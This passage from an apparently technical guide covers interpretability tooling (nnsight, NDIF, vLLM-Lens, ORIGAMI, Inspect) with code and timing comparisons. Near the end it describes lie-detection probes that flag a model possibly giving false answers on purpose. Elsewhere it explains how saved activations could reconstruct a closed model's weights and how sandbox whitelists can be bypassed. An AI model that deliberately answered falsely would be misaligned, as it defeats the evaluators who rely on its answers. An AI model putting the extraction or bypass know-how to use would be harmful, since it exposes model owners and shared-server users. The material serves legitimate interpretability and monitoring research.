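with lm.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        eiffel = lm.model.layers[-1].output[:, -1].save()
    with tracer.invoke("The Great Wall is in"):
        wall = lm.model.layers[-1].output[:, -1].save()
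```

The model processes both prompts in one pass, but the code in each invoke can access only that invoke's rows of the batch. In version 0.6.2, each invoke has its own worker thread, and the order rule applies to each one separately, so both invokes above can read the last layer. An invoke without a prompt covers the whole batch. Code that should run after an unbounded generation loop can go in an invoke like this, because the loop blocks only the invoke that contains it.

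### Reaching inside modules and beyond transformers

nnsight's source tracing feature lets researchers reach values that a module computes partway through, such as attention patterns. It rewrites the module's forward function so that they can access each operation in it. Printing `.source` for a GPT-2 attention module lists the operations by name, such as `attention_interface_0`, and the researcher can then read an operation's output like any other output.

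A block can also call a module at a point where the model wouldn't. This makes it easy to use the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's last steps to an earlier layer to see which token the model would favour at that depth:

```python
with lm.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    hidden = lm.model.layers[20].output
    token = lm.lm_head(lm.model.norm(hidden))[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
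```

Here `norm` is the final normalisation and `lm_head` is the output map. The code doesn't break the order rule, because it runs these two modules itself instead of waiting for the model to reach them.

`NNsight(net)` wraps any PyTorch model, not just transformers. NDIF's example is a two-layer network that turns five numbers into ten and then into two. The library also has ready-made wrappers for image-generating diffusion models and for vLLM, a fast serving engine. Models written in JAX, an alternative to PyTorch, require a different tool, such as Penzai.

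### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to forget `.save()`. Python discards unsaved values at the end of the block, so the program in the first example would have no logits to print. Saving everything isn't a good idea for large models, because the saved activations take up memory and a remote run has to send them back.

Reading modules in the wrong order usually produces an `OutOfOrderError`, but NDIF's page for version 0.6.2 warns that the code can also deadlock (wait forever). Swapping two lines often fixes the problem, but an experiment that uses a later layer to change an earlier one, such as layer 20 to change layer 5, needs a second pass through the model.

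Other errors are harder to trace because the message appears far from the cause. If the line that defines a variable comes after an unbounded generation loop, that line doesn't run. The program fails only later, with a `NameError` that identifies the missing variable but not the loop.

nnsight's `scan` function lets a researcher check for mismatched sizes without a full run. It passes fake tensors, which have shapes but no contents, through the model. One of the paper's examples trains a probe on Llama 3.1 405B but creates the probe for vectors of 4,096 numbers, while the model's residual stream is 16,384 numbers wide. A scan would show the correct width beforehand. Without one, the code would fail at the first multiplication, after the researcher had sent it to NDIF and waited for a turn.

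The worst errors produce no message. In the 0.6.2 documentation, the output of a GPT-2 layer is a tuple, a short list of items, and `.output[0]` selects the residual stream. In the 0.8.4 documentation, the output is the residual stream itself, a plain tensor, so `.output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. Suppose a researcher runs the older line `model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:] = 0` on four prompts. If the output is a tuple, the line zeroes the layer's output for all four prompts, but if it is a plain tensor, only the first is zeroed and the average effect over the batch will be about a quarter of what it should be. Printing the model's structure or the shape of the output before an experiment guards against this.

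Code from older tutorials may also need changes elsewhere. For example, the paper's scripts load models with `LanguageModel` and call `loss.backward()` as an ordinary line, whereas the 0.8.4 documentation loads models with `TransformersModel` and uses a `with` block for the backward pass.

### Freedom against uniform names

nnsight gives access to a model as its programmers wrote it. A researcher can therefore use it on a new PyTorch architecture without waiting for anyone to write an adapter, and no rewritten forward pass can introduce errors of its own. TransformerLens 3.0 has moved in the same direction by running Hugging Face's code, but it still needs an adapter for each architecture.

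The drawback is that experiments don't transfer as easily between models. The researcher has to adapt the code to each model's names, and one model may return a tuple where another returns a tensor. Names from source tracing depend on the function's code, so they can change when that code changes. TransformerLens uses uniform names, so a loop over ten models usually needs no special cases. Add-ons to nnsight, such as nnterp, also provide common names.

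Speed is a weaker reason to choose between nnsight and TransformerLens. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, it took 0.335 seconds in nnsight and 0.332 in TransformerLens, a difference well within the margin of error. With the smaller GPT-2 XL, it took 0.07 seconds in nnsight and 0.21 in TransformerLens. Loading Llama took about 6 seconds in nnsight and 21 in TransformerLens, probably because TransformerLens was converting the weights to its own format. Both libraries have changed their designs since those tests, and TransformerLens no longer processes weights by default, so the gap in loading time may have narrowed.

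The nnsight library is the more natural choice for a study of one unusual model, or for a study that needs training loops and custom operations inside the forward pass. TransformerLens suits a study that measures the same quantity in many supported language models, because its maintainers have already matched up the models' corresponding parts. With either library, researchers still have to check that they selected the activation they meant to study.

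## How NDIF runs experiments on models its users cannot host

NDIF runs nnsight experiments on its own machines, so its users don't need GPUs. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops the service with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. According to NDIF, its computing capacity comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe on Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights take up 140 GB. She has 1,000 statements labelled true or false, and needs one activation vector for each. On a laptop, she could write:

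```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

lm = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-70B")

with lm.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    vectors = lm.model.layers[40].output[:, -1].save()
```

Without `dispatch=True`, nnsight downloads only a description of the model, not the weights. The tracing block saves the residual stream after layer 40 at the last token of each statement. Apart from `remote=True`, the block is the same as for a model on the user's own machine.

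### From the laptop to NDIF and back

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the route that a request takes. In their design, which dates from when nnsight sent a graph instead of code, the process is:

1. nnsight packages the experiment with the prompts and the model's name, and sends it to NDIF's web server.
2. The server stores the request and puts it in a queue.
3. A routing service passes the request to the GPUs that hold Llama 3.1 70B.
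4. Those GPUs run the model and the experiment together.
5. NDIF puts the saved values in a store on the web server and notifies the laptop over a connection that has stayed open. nnsight then downloads the values into `vectors`.

The fourth step is complicated because the largest models don't fit on one GPU. NDIF splits them by tensor parallelism, so each GPU holds a slice, or shard, of every layer. The first shard receives the request and sends the whole experiment to the others. No shard starts until all of them have it.

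Splitting a layer across GPUs changes where its activations are. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 neurons, so with eight GPUs, each one computes 6,656 of them. Neuron 10,000 is then neuron 3,344 on the second GPU. An ordinary hook could not read it as number 10,000, because no GPU has that many neurons.

NDIF avoids this problem by collecting the slices into a complete tensor whenever the experiment uses an activation. It runs the experiment's code on that tensor, then splits the result the same way. This adds traffic between the GPUs, but the researcher can number the neurons as if the model were not split. NDIF's *The Fabric* page therefore suggests developing an experiment on a small local model and then sending the same code to a large one.

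NDIF also has to load these models without putting all the weights on one GPU. Like nnsight on a laptop, it starts with a version of the model that has no weights. As it reads the weights from the files, it splits each part and limits how much unsplit data is in memory at any time.

### Which models are available

In June 2026, NDIF's home page listed two models as "hot" and two as "warm". It didn't define the terms, but hot usually means loaded and ready to use, and warm usually means that the system can load the model fairly quickly. The page also listed NDIF's hardware as one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each.

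An H200 has 141 GB of memory, according to NCSA's *Delta* page, so the eight together have 1,128 GB. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* page gives 48 GB for each A40, or 192 GB per machine. These figures show where each model could fit:

| Model | Status | Size of weights | Smallest option that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hot | 16 GB | One A40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hot | 140 GB | One machine with four A40s |
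| Llama 3.1 405B | Warm | 810 GB | The H200 machine |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | Warm | 671 GB | The H200 machine |

The sizes assume 16 bits per parameter for Llama and 8 bits for DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek released mostly in 8-bit form. The two warm models together need 1,481 GB, more than the H200 machine's GPUs can hold, which is probably why NDIF loads them on demand.

NDIF also advertises gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can ask it to deploy other models, including checkpoints saved during training. This matters for research on recent models, since Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025. The selection changes, and the current list is on a status page mentioned in NDIF's *Get Started* guide.

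### Who can use the service

To use NDIF, a researcher needs a free API key, a code that identifies her to the service. NDIF offers its computing resources to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They create an account through CILogin, which lets people sign in with their university login.

Other descriptions of the rule differ. NDIF's guide describes all the hosted models as "open for public use". The *Remote Execution* guide for lmprobe, a separate library for training probes, warns that only users based in the US can access NDIF. A researcher in Nairobi with a collaborator in Boston would qualify under the rule on NDIF's own site but not under lmprobe's version. She should ask NDIF whether she qualifies before planning a study around it.

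For some models, users also need the developer's permission. Meta, for example, asks people to accept a licence before they download Llama from Hugging Face. nnsight also gets its description of the model from Hugging Face, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that someone without Meta's permission therefore can't send a request for Llama to NDIF.

People who don't write code can run some experiments in a web browser with NDIF's Workbench. nnsight is available worldwide, and NDIF's server software is public, so institutions with their own GPUs can set up a similar service, as the European pilot eDIF has done.

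### Why the experiment has to move to the model

NDIF could instead run the model, send every activation to the researcher, and leave the analysis to her. The amount of data makes this impractical. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, and each number takes 2 bytes. Saving the residual stream after every layer therefore takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 1.31 \text{ MB per token}$$

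If each of the researcher's 1,000 prompts has 500 tokens, the total is 655 GB. Downloading it would take about three hours at 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of the paper's tests. The weights are only 140 GB, so downloading the whole model would be more than four times as fast.

The code at the start of this section saves one layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. With 1,000 prompts, 8,192 values per prompt and 2 bytes per value, the result is about 16 MB, which takes less than a second to download. The researcher can then train her probe on the laptop.

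She could reduce the download further by training the probe on NDIF in the same session. A linear probe on this layer has 8,193 parameters, or about 33 KB at 4 bytes each. The saving would be much larger for a study that needs every token at every layer. If she only wants each layer's average activation, for example, NDIF can calculate the averages and return 80 vectors totaling 1.31 MB.

### Compared with a researcher's own GPUs

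Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested whether remote execution saves time for someone who has enough GPUs to run the model locally. They used Meta's OPT family of open-weight models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In one condition, they loaded each model on a machine with four H100 GPUs, as a researcher with her own cluster allocation would. In the other, they sent the experiment to an NDIF server that had already loaded the model.

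The experiment was activation patching on a single batch of 32 sentences. The sentences came from a dataset that tests whether a model can work out which of two people receives something. These are some of the average times in seconds:

| Parameters | Own GPUs: loading | Own GPUs: patching | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
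| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

Patching alone was slower on NDIF at every model size, because the request and the results have to cross a network. But NDIF's set-up took less than half a second, while larger models took longer to load on the researchers' own GPUs. For the 66-billion-parameter model, the total time was 25.6 seconds on their GPUs and 3.2 seconds on NDIF.

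Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution is faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. If set-up and patching times are added together, NDIF is slightly faster even at 1.3 billion parameters (1.04 seconds against 1.31), although its times at that size varied a lot.

NDIF's speed advantage depends on how many batches the researcher runs, because on her own GPUs she has to load the model only once. If she sent batches of the 66-billion-parameter experiment to NDIF one at a time, each would take 0.85 seconds longer than on her own GPUs. After 28 batches, her own GPUs would have taken less time in total, including loading. Putting many batches in one session should reduce the difference, because the request then crosses the network only once.

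The comparison also assumes that NDIF has the model in memory. A warm model has to load first, so the person who requests it has to wait. In the paper, loading Llama 3.1 70B on the researchers' own GPUs took 43.6 seconds. If loading time is proportional to model size, the 405-billion-parameter version would take about four minutes, and longer if NDIF first had to download the weights.

The test also leaves out the time a researcher waits for a cluster allocation and the time her request waits in NDIF's queue. Either wait could easily be longer than the 22 seconds NDIF saved in the largest test. For most of NDIF's intended users, though, a difference of seconds matters less than being able to run the experiment at all.

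### Compared with Petals

Petals is another way to run a model too big for one research group. Volunteers each load a few layers on their own computers, and the residual stream travels from one computer to the next over the internet. A researcher can also change activations, but only on her own machine. Petals sends her the residual stream at the chosen layer, she edits it, and her machine sends it back so the remaining layers can run.

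Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up private copies of Petals and NDIF on the same single-GPU server and connected to it over a 60 MB/s network. They first tested inference with no intervention. Petals sends the prompt's embeddings to the server and returns the final residual stream, so they had NDIF return that too, although it could have returned just the next token. The two systems took about the same time.

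They then tested activation patching, and NDIF was much faster. It edited the activations on the server, calculated the logit differences there and returned only those.

Suppose a researcher runs a larger study, patching Llama 3.1 70B with a batch of 32 prompts of 15 tokens each. The residual stream at one layer is 32 × 15 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 7.9 MB. Sending it to her machine and back takes about a quarter of a second at 60 MB/s. Patching every layer and position separately takes 1,200 runs, so the transfers alone would take more than five minutes. By comparison, the 32 logit differences from each run take up 128 bytes.

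Both systems ran on the same server, so better hardware can't explain the difference in the paper's test. The test didn't include Petals' public network, where the layers are spread across volunteers' computers and the speed depends on their connections. Petals also keeps the researcher's code on her own machine, so nobody else has to trust it, but these timings don't measure that advantage.

### Queues and outages

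In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, NDIF ran one request at a time on each model. They call this sequential co-tenancy, because users share one loaded copy of a model but take turns. To test it under load, they simulated between 1 and 100 users, all sending requests to Llama 3.1 8B within a 30-second window. Each request had a prompt of up to 24 words and saved the output of one randomly chosen layer.

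The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became more variable. A simple queue would produce the same pattern. If each request takes a fifth of a second and 100 people are waiting, the last person gets a result after 20 seconds.

The requests in the simulation were about as small as possible. A session that trains an adapter might take several minutes, and if NDIF runs it without a break, everyone else who wants the same model has to wait. Waiting time on a normal working day depends on what other users are running, so the simulation can't predict it.

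Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to combine several users' requests in one forward pass. Each user would get separate rows of the batch, much as each invoke does in nnsight. The GPUs would do more work per pass, but all the requests in a batch would have to start together, and a long prompt from one user could slow the others.

A shared service can also stop working for everyone at once. In June 2026, NDIF had only one machine with H200s. If that machine fails or Delta closes for maintenance, users will probably lose access to the two largest models until service resumes. A researcher with a deadline can save the activations she needs in advance, or test her method on a smaller model she can run herself.

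Updates can also disrupt a study. NDIF (2025) announced in spring 2025 that its hosted models were running on nnsight 0.4, and in June it prereleased version 0.5, which changed how nnsight runs experiments. A researcher who works locally can keep the old version until she finishes, but one who uses NDIF may have to update her code when the server changes, so she should record the version with her results.

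### Sharing a model with strangers

When users share one copy of a model, one user's intervention might remain active during the next user's request. A malicious user could also try to change the weights, read other people's prompts or take control of the server.

Researchers at Anthropic used Garcon, an internal system that came before nnsight, to attach hooks to large models on a remote cluster. The hooks could contain any code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that this made it unsafe for several users to share a model, so each user needed a separate copy. With separate copies, ten people studying Llama 3.1 405B at the same time would need 8.1 TB of GPU memory for the weights, while a single shared copy needs 810 GB.

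The original nnsight instead limited its intervention graph to operations it supported, such as adding two tensors or selecting some of their numbers. Such a graph could not open a file or connect to another computer, and the server could check every operation before running any of them. NDIF also removed each experiment's hooks when the experiment finished, and gave users a copy of the parameters instead of the originals. A user could still send a graph that used up all the memory, but stealing data would be much harder.

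That argument no longer fully applies, because NDIF advertised the "ability to run any code" inside the tracing block when it prereleased nnsight 0.5. So nnsight now sends the kind of code that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered unsafe to run on a shared model.

The table of contents of NDIF's technical documentation for nnsight lists a "Python Module Whitelist" under remote execution. Such a whitelist limits which Python modules an experiment can use. It could, for example, allow PyTorch and block the module that gives access to the computer's files.

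The whitelist stops the simplest attacks and many accidents, but alone it protects less well than the graph did. Python objects contain references to other parts of the language, and attackers have often used these to reach blocked functions without importing anything. A secure service would need further barriers, such as running the experiment in a process with very few permissions. It is unclear which of these barriers NDIF uses.

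Inspect runs untrusted commands in a sandbox, away from the rest of the evaluation. NDIF can't do this directly, because an nnsight experiment has to read and change the model's activations while the model runs. If NDIF put users' code in a separate container, it would have to pass activations in and out at every intervention. That would be faster than Petals' transfers over the internet, but it would still slow down experiments that use many layers.

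The risk is lower than on an anonymous service, since users sign in through their universities. The weights also need little protection, because most people can download them from Hugging Face. Other users' prompts, results and account keys are more valuable. A researcher who works with medical records or other confidential text should run nnsight on her own institution's machines unless NDIF can explain how it would protect the data.

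### Models that NDIF cannot host

NDIF can host only models whose weights it can obtain, which excludes closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation and argue that companies could run a similar service on their own servers, so that researchers could study a closed model's internals without getting the weights.

*NDIF resilient ecosystem* makes a policy case for this kind of access. It argues that closed models concentrate power and knowledge in a few companies, while open models leave nobody accountable for the damage they cause. With a service like NDIF, researchers could examine and change a model's computation while the company kept custody of the model.

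However, a researcher who can save any activation can also work out the weights. Suppose one step of the model multiplies an input of 8,192 numbers by a square matrix $W$ to get an output of the same size, as the last step of the attention part does in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. She saves the inputs and outputs for 8,192 different tokens, and puts them in the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Since $Y = XW$,

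$$W = X^{-1}Y$$

as long as the inputs are varied enough for $X$ to have an inverse. Rounding makes the answer slightly inexact, but she can save more tokens and fit $W$ to all of them. The two matrices take up 268 MB, which is less than five seconds of download at 60 MB/s. Repeating this for each matrix would eventually give her most of the model.

A company would therefore have to limit what leaves its servers. For example, it could return a probe's accuracy or the effect of a patch, but not raw activations. It would also have to check that an experiment's results didn't have model weights hidden in them. That is easier with a graph of known operations than with arbitrary Python code, so the change to nnsight made it harder to offer for closed models, even though it was more convenient for open ones.

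## Reading internals inside fast serving software

In its published tests, NDIF handled requests for a model one at a time. Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang run many at once, which makes studies that need a lot of text much faster. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, describes one such study in *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*. The company saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, or about 33 TB after compression, to analyse Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. This would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second and less than two days at 20,000.

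Engines reach such speeds partly by rearranging the forward pass, and code that reads or changes activations has to cope with the new arrangement.

### Many requests in each pass

To generate a token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from its memory. The weights of Meta's OPT-30B take up 60 GB, and an H100 reads about 3.3 TB per second, so each pass through the model takes at least 18 milliseconds. A single request therefore can't get more than about 55 tokens per second. If 50 requests share each pass, the GPU still reads the weights only once, and the total can approach 2,750 tokens per second.

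Ordinary PyTorch code can also process prompts in batches, but a batch usually stays the same until its longest reply is finished. Suppose four replies need 50, 100, 150 and 500 tokens. The batch runs for 500 passes with four places in each, and only 800 of those 2,000 places produce a needed token. Serving engines instead use continuous batching, which gives a finished reply's place to a waiting request before the next pass.

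The layout of the activations changes too. Ordinary code arranges them by prompt, then by token. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *ORIGAMI*, explain that serving engines put the tokens of all the requests into one long list, with one row per token. Suppose requests A and D are new prompts of 6 and 4 tokens, while B and C are partway through their replies and have one token each. B then finishes, and E, a new prompt of 5 tokens, takes its place:

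| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | rows 0–5 | row 6 | row 7 | rows 8–11 | |
| The next pass | row 0 | | row 1 | row 2 | rows 3–7 |

A hook that adds a steering vector to row 6 would steer B in one pass and the fourth token of E's prompt in the next. A hook that changes every row would steer every request. The tool therefore must match rows to requests at every pass.

Two other optimisations also limit what hooks can read. Normally the CPU launches each GPU operation separately. Serving engines instead record the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, which the GPU then replays. No Python code runs during a replay, so an ordinary PyTorch hook has no effect. Engines also use FlashAttention, which calculates attention in small tiles and never stores the full attention pattern, so a hook can't read it.

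### How vLLM-Lens tracks each request

vLLM-Lens is a plug-in for vLLM that appeared on UK AISI's code site in 2026. The announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, describes how it handles a request:

1. The researcher adds an instruction to the usual generation settings, such as `output_residual_stream` with a list of layers to save, or `apply_steering_vectors`. The plug-in intercepts the request, attaches PyTorch hooks to the model if they aren't there yet, and sends any steering vectors to the GPUs' worker processes.
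2. At every pass, vLLM keeps a list of where each request's tokens start and which request they belong to. For the first pass in the table above, the boundaries are 0, 6, 7, 8 and 12. The hooks look up these boundaries and steer or save only the rows of the request that asked for it. Saved activations go to the CPU's memory in compressed form, with no loss of precision.
3. When the reply is complete, the plug-in collects the activations and attaches them to the response. vLLM often runs a little past the end of a reply, so the plug-in first cuts off the surplus.

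This also works when vLLM splits each layer across several GPUs. Each GPU ends up with a complete copy of the residual stream, so vLLM-Lens steers every copy and saves only one. An MLP's neurons are divided among the GPUs, so NDIF has to gather the slices before an experiment can use them.

Each request has its own instructions, so one can have a steering vector, another a probe and a third no intervention, even if all three share the same forward passes. Researchers who wanted both fast generation and access to activations often generated text with vLLM, then loaded the model again in Hugging Face's Transformers library to study its activations.

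### nnsight on vLLM, and ORIGAMI

nnsight also has a wrapper for vLLM. Its main advantage is freedom, because the researcher writes the intervention as Python code instead of choosing from a short list of operations. When vLLM-Lens came out, the wrapper had only recently gained tensor parallelism. It still lacked pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different GPUs, and worked with only one version of vLLM. The *vLLM-Lens* announcement also complains that nnsight's intervention graph was hard to debug. That criticism fits the older design better than the current one, which runs the researcher's code directly.

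ORIGAMI, a research system from the Technion in Israel, instead builds interventions into the CUDA graph. The researcher states whether the intervention reads or writes, which part of the layer it uses, which layers it covers, and any condition for running it. In one example, the system compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector. If the two are similar enough, it adds a vector at layers 15 to 23 to make the model refuse the request. ORIGAMI translates the researcher's description into GPU operations, which vLLM records along with the rest of the model.

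ORIGAMI keeps requests separate using a table with one bit for each combination of request and intervention. Each operation uses its bits to select the rows it acts on. The engine updates the table before every pass but keeps it at the same memory address, so the recorded graph remains valid.

To extract attention patterns, ORIGAMI replaces FlashAttention with a variant that keeps only the weights above a threshold. This saves memory because each token's attention weights add up to 1, so at most 20 can be 0.05 or higher, however long the prompt is. In Blum and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B with inputs of about 16,000 tokens, extracting attention this way reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for calculating it a second time.

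ORIGAMI is less flexible than nnsight. It can intervene at eight places in a layer, which was enough for all 20 published methods that Blum and colleagues surveyed. Users have to write any new calculation as a low-level GPU program, and someone has to place the hooks by hand for each new architecture. ORIGAMI also doesn't strictly separate the memory of different interventions, which would matter on a service shared by strangers.

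### What the speed tests measured

The patching test in which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared nnsight with TransformerLens also included two smaller libraries, baukit and pyvene. None of the four used a serving engine. These are the average times in seconds:

| | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.352 | 0.073 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.348 | 0.074 |
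| nnsight | 6.0 | 0.335 | 0.073 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.332 | 0.205 |

Baukit and pyvene were about as fast as nnsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers with their own GPUs should choose a library on other grounds, such as features and ease of use.

vLLM-Lens's developers got very different results. They generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B on a single GPU and saved one layer's residual stream for every token:

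| | Time relative to vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| vLLM alone, saving no activations | about 0.8 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Transformers | 8.1 |
| nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the two tests measured different work. Patching a batch of 32 short prompts takes only a few forward passes and generates no replies. Every library gets the same batch, and the GPU does nearly the same arithmetic with each. Each new token in a reply needs another forward pass, so the total time to generate 1,000 replies depends on how many requests are processed in each pass.

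Memory limits how many requests the GPU can process at once. For every token in every active request, the model stores intermediate results from its attention layers to avoid recomputing them. In OPT-30B, these take up about 1.4 MB per token. An 80 GB GPU has 20 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 29 requests of 500 tokens each. vLLM allocates this memory as replies grow and adjusts the batch while running. For Transformers and TransformerLens, the developers instead started with a fixed batch of 512 prompts and halved it until the run fit into memory.

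It is less clear why TransformerLens took 5.5 times as long as Transformers. Some of the difference may come from small delays in each forward pass. These delays matter little when a large model processes whole prompts, but more when the GPU has less to do, as with GPT-2 XL or when a model generates one token at a time.

nnsight's result has a better explanation. Version 0.6.3 was slower on vLLM than Transformers was without it, which the *vLLM-Lens* announcement attributes mostly to problems that NDIF was already fixing. In a provisional test of the fix, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. NDIF has released several versions since then, so the factor of 10.6 is a poor guide to nnsight today.

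The developers also caution that they had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same computer cluster they used for the comparison, which may have favoured it, and that they didn't test nnsight's remote execution. They expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in audits that mix steering, probes and ordinary questions, but they didn't measure this.

Tools that work with the serving engine also did better in later tests. Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the average time between tokens. It was 1.2% longer with ORIGAMI than with vLLM without steering, 154% longer with nnsight and 443% longer with TransformerLens. Their claim that ORIGAMI's overhead is up to two orders of magnitude lower refers to this added time. In total, nnsight took about 2.5 times as long per token as ORIGAMI, and TransformerLens about 5.4 times as long.

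Blum and colleagues also tried EasySteer, a steering tool for vLLM with a mode that uses CUDA graphs. For simple steering, EasySteer was about as fast as ORIGAMI. This suggests that most of the speed comes from keeping the engine's optimisations, not from anything unique to ORIGAMI.

A newer tool, interp-engine, runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia and also uses vLLM by default. Lin (2026) claims in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the tool has over 40 times the throughput of Transformers for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Lin's demonstration with that model, interp-engine finished generating about 7 times as fast. The larger figure probably comes from running many requests at once, which a single demonstration doesn't benefit from.

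Each of these tests comes from developers of one of the tools being compared. In all of them, serving engines generate text much faster, but how much faster depends heavily on the model, the batch and the software version. A researcher running a few hundred short prompts may gain nothing, since starting a vLLM server can take several minutes for a large model.

### Models that need several machines

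Some models don't fit on one machine at all, and researchers have reported behaviours in the largest open-weight models that they didn't find in smaller ones. To show that vLLM-Lens can handle such models, its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from a role-playing dataset. Each machine had four H100 GPUs:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
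| GPT OSS | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

For the three largest models, vLLM-Lens split each layer across the four GPUs of one machine and placed different layers on different machines. Kimi K2.5 took 4 minutes 26 seconds, or about 0.7 seconds per sample.

Kimi K2.5 has 37 times as many parameters as Gemma 3, but its run took only a little over twice as long. One reason is that it ran on eight times as many GPUs. Another is that Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token, whereas Gemma 3 uses all of them. In total, the Kimi run used about 71 minutes of GPU time and the Gemma run about 4.

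There are no equivalent times for nnsight because its vLLM version ran out of memory in the developers' tests with more than about 100 samples, even with small models and on several machines. The table therefore shows that these experiments are feasible, but not how much faster vLLM-Lens is than an alternative.

### Scoring an answer and a probe together

An Inspect evaluation normally scores only what a model writes, but with vLLM-Lens it can also score a probe's output on the model's activations. Other packages can add model providers to Inspect, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Model APIs* guide explains. Installing vLLM-Lens adds one, and the package's page, *vLLM-lens* (Cooney, 2026), shows how to use it.

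Suppose a researcher has trained a probe to detect lies and wants to apply it to the geography test. Without the import lines, the evaluation could look like this, with a scorer adapted from the *vLLM-Lens* announcement:

```python
@scorer(metrics=[mean()])
def lie_probe(probe, layer):
    request = {"output_residual_stream": [layer]}
    settings = GenerateConfig(extra_body={"extra_args": request}, max_tokens=1)

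    async def score(state: TaskState, target: Target):
        reply = await get_model().generate(state.messages, config=settings)
        saved = reply.metadata["activations"]
        readings = probe(saved["residual_stream"][0])
        return Score(value=readings.mean().item())
    return score

@task
def geography():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("geography.csv"),
        solver=generate(),
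        scorer=[match(), lie_probe(PROBE, layer=21)],
    )
```

`PROBE` stands for the trained probe. The prefix `vllm-lens` in the model's name selects the provider:

```bash
inspect eval geography.py --model vllm-lens/meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
```

For each question, `generate()` and `match()` work as before. `lie_probe` then sends the whole conversation back to the model and asks for one more token. The researcher doesn't need that token, but the model has to process the question and the reply again to produce it. As it does, vLLM-Lens saves the residual stream at layer 21 for every token. The probe turns each of these vectors into a number, and the scorer averages the numbers. Researchers usually apply a probe to only some of the tokens, such as those in the reply.

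Processing a finished reply is much faster than generating it, because the model can take in all its tokens together. If the tokens are the same, the activations match those from the original reply, apart from rounding. The tokens might differ for a reasoning model, because the software that formats conversations often leaves out reasoning from earlier turns. The researcher can avoid this by asking for activations in the original call.

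The scorer saves one number per question, not the activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's residual stream takes about 8 KB per token, so saving it for 200 conversations of 500 tokens each would add more than 800 MB.

With both scores in the same log, the researcher can compare them question by question. Suppose the model gets 50 of the 200 questions wrong. If the probe's readings are no higher for those 50 than for the correct answers, the model probably just made mistakes. If they are much higher for 20 of them, the model may have given false answers on purpose. Before concluding this, she would need to check that the probe works on this type of question. For example, she could instruct the model to lie on half of the questions and see whether the readings separate the two halves.

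She could also replace the probe with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. In Cooney's example, vLLM-Lens inserts a saved activation into the oracle's residual stream, at a position reserved for it in the prompt. The oracle is a LoRA adapter, so it and the model under study can share one loaded copy of the weights.

### Inspect's built-in providers

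Inspect has its own providers for two interpretability libraries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* guide. One is for nnterp, the add-on that gives nnsight models uniform names. This command runs the geography test on GPT-2 and includes the model's hidden states, another name for the residual stream after each layer, in the output's metadata:

```bash
inspect eval geography.py --model nnterp/openai-community/gpt2 -M hidden_states=true
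```

A custom scorer can then apply a probe to them. Without the last option, nnterp returns only the reply. This is an easy way to start with a small model, but nnterp runs on Transformers, so it will be much slower than vLLM-Lens on a long evaluation.

The other provider is for TransformerLens. The researcher loads a `HookedTransformer` in Python, attaches her hooks, and passes the model to Inspect. She could then run the same test with and without an intervention, such as switching off one attention head, to see how the score changes. Because she has to load the model first, she can't choose it on the command line. The provider also doesn't support tool calls, which rules out most agent evaluations, including the coding task with the faulty date function.

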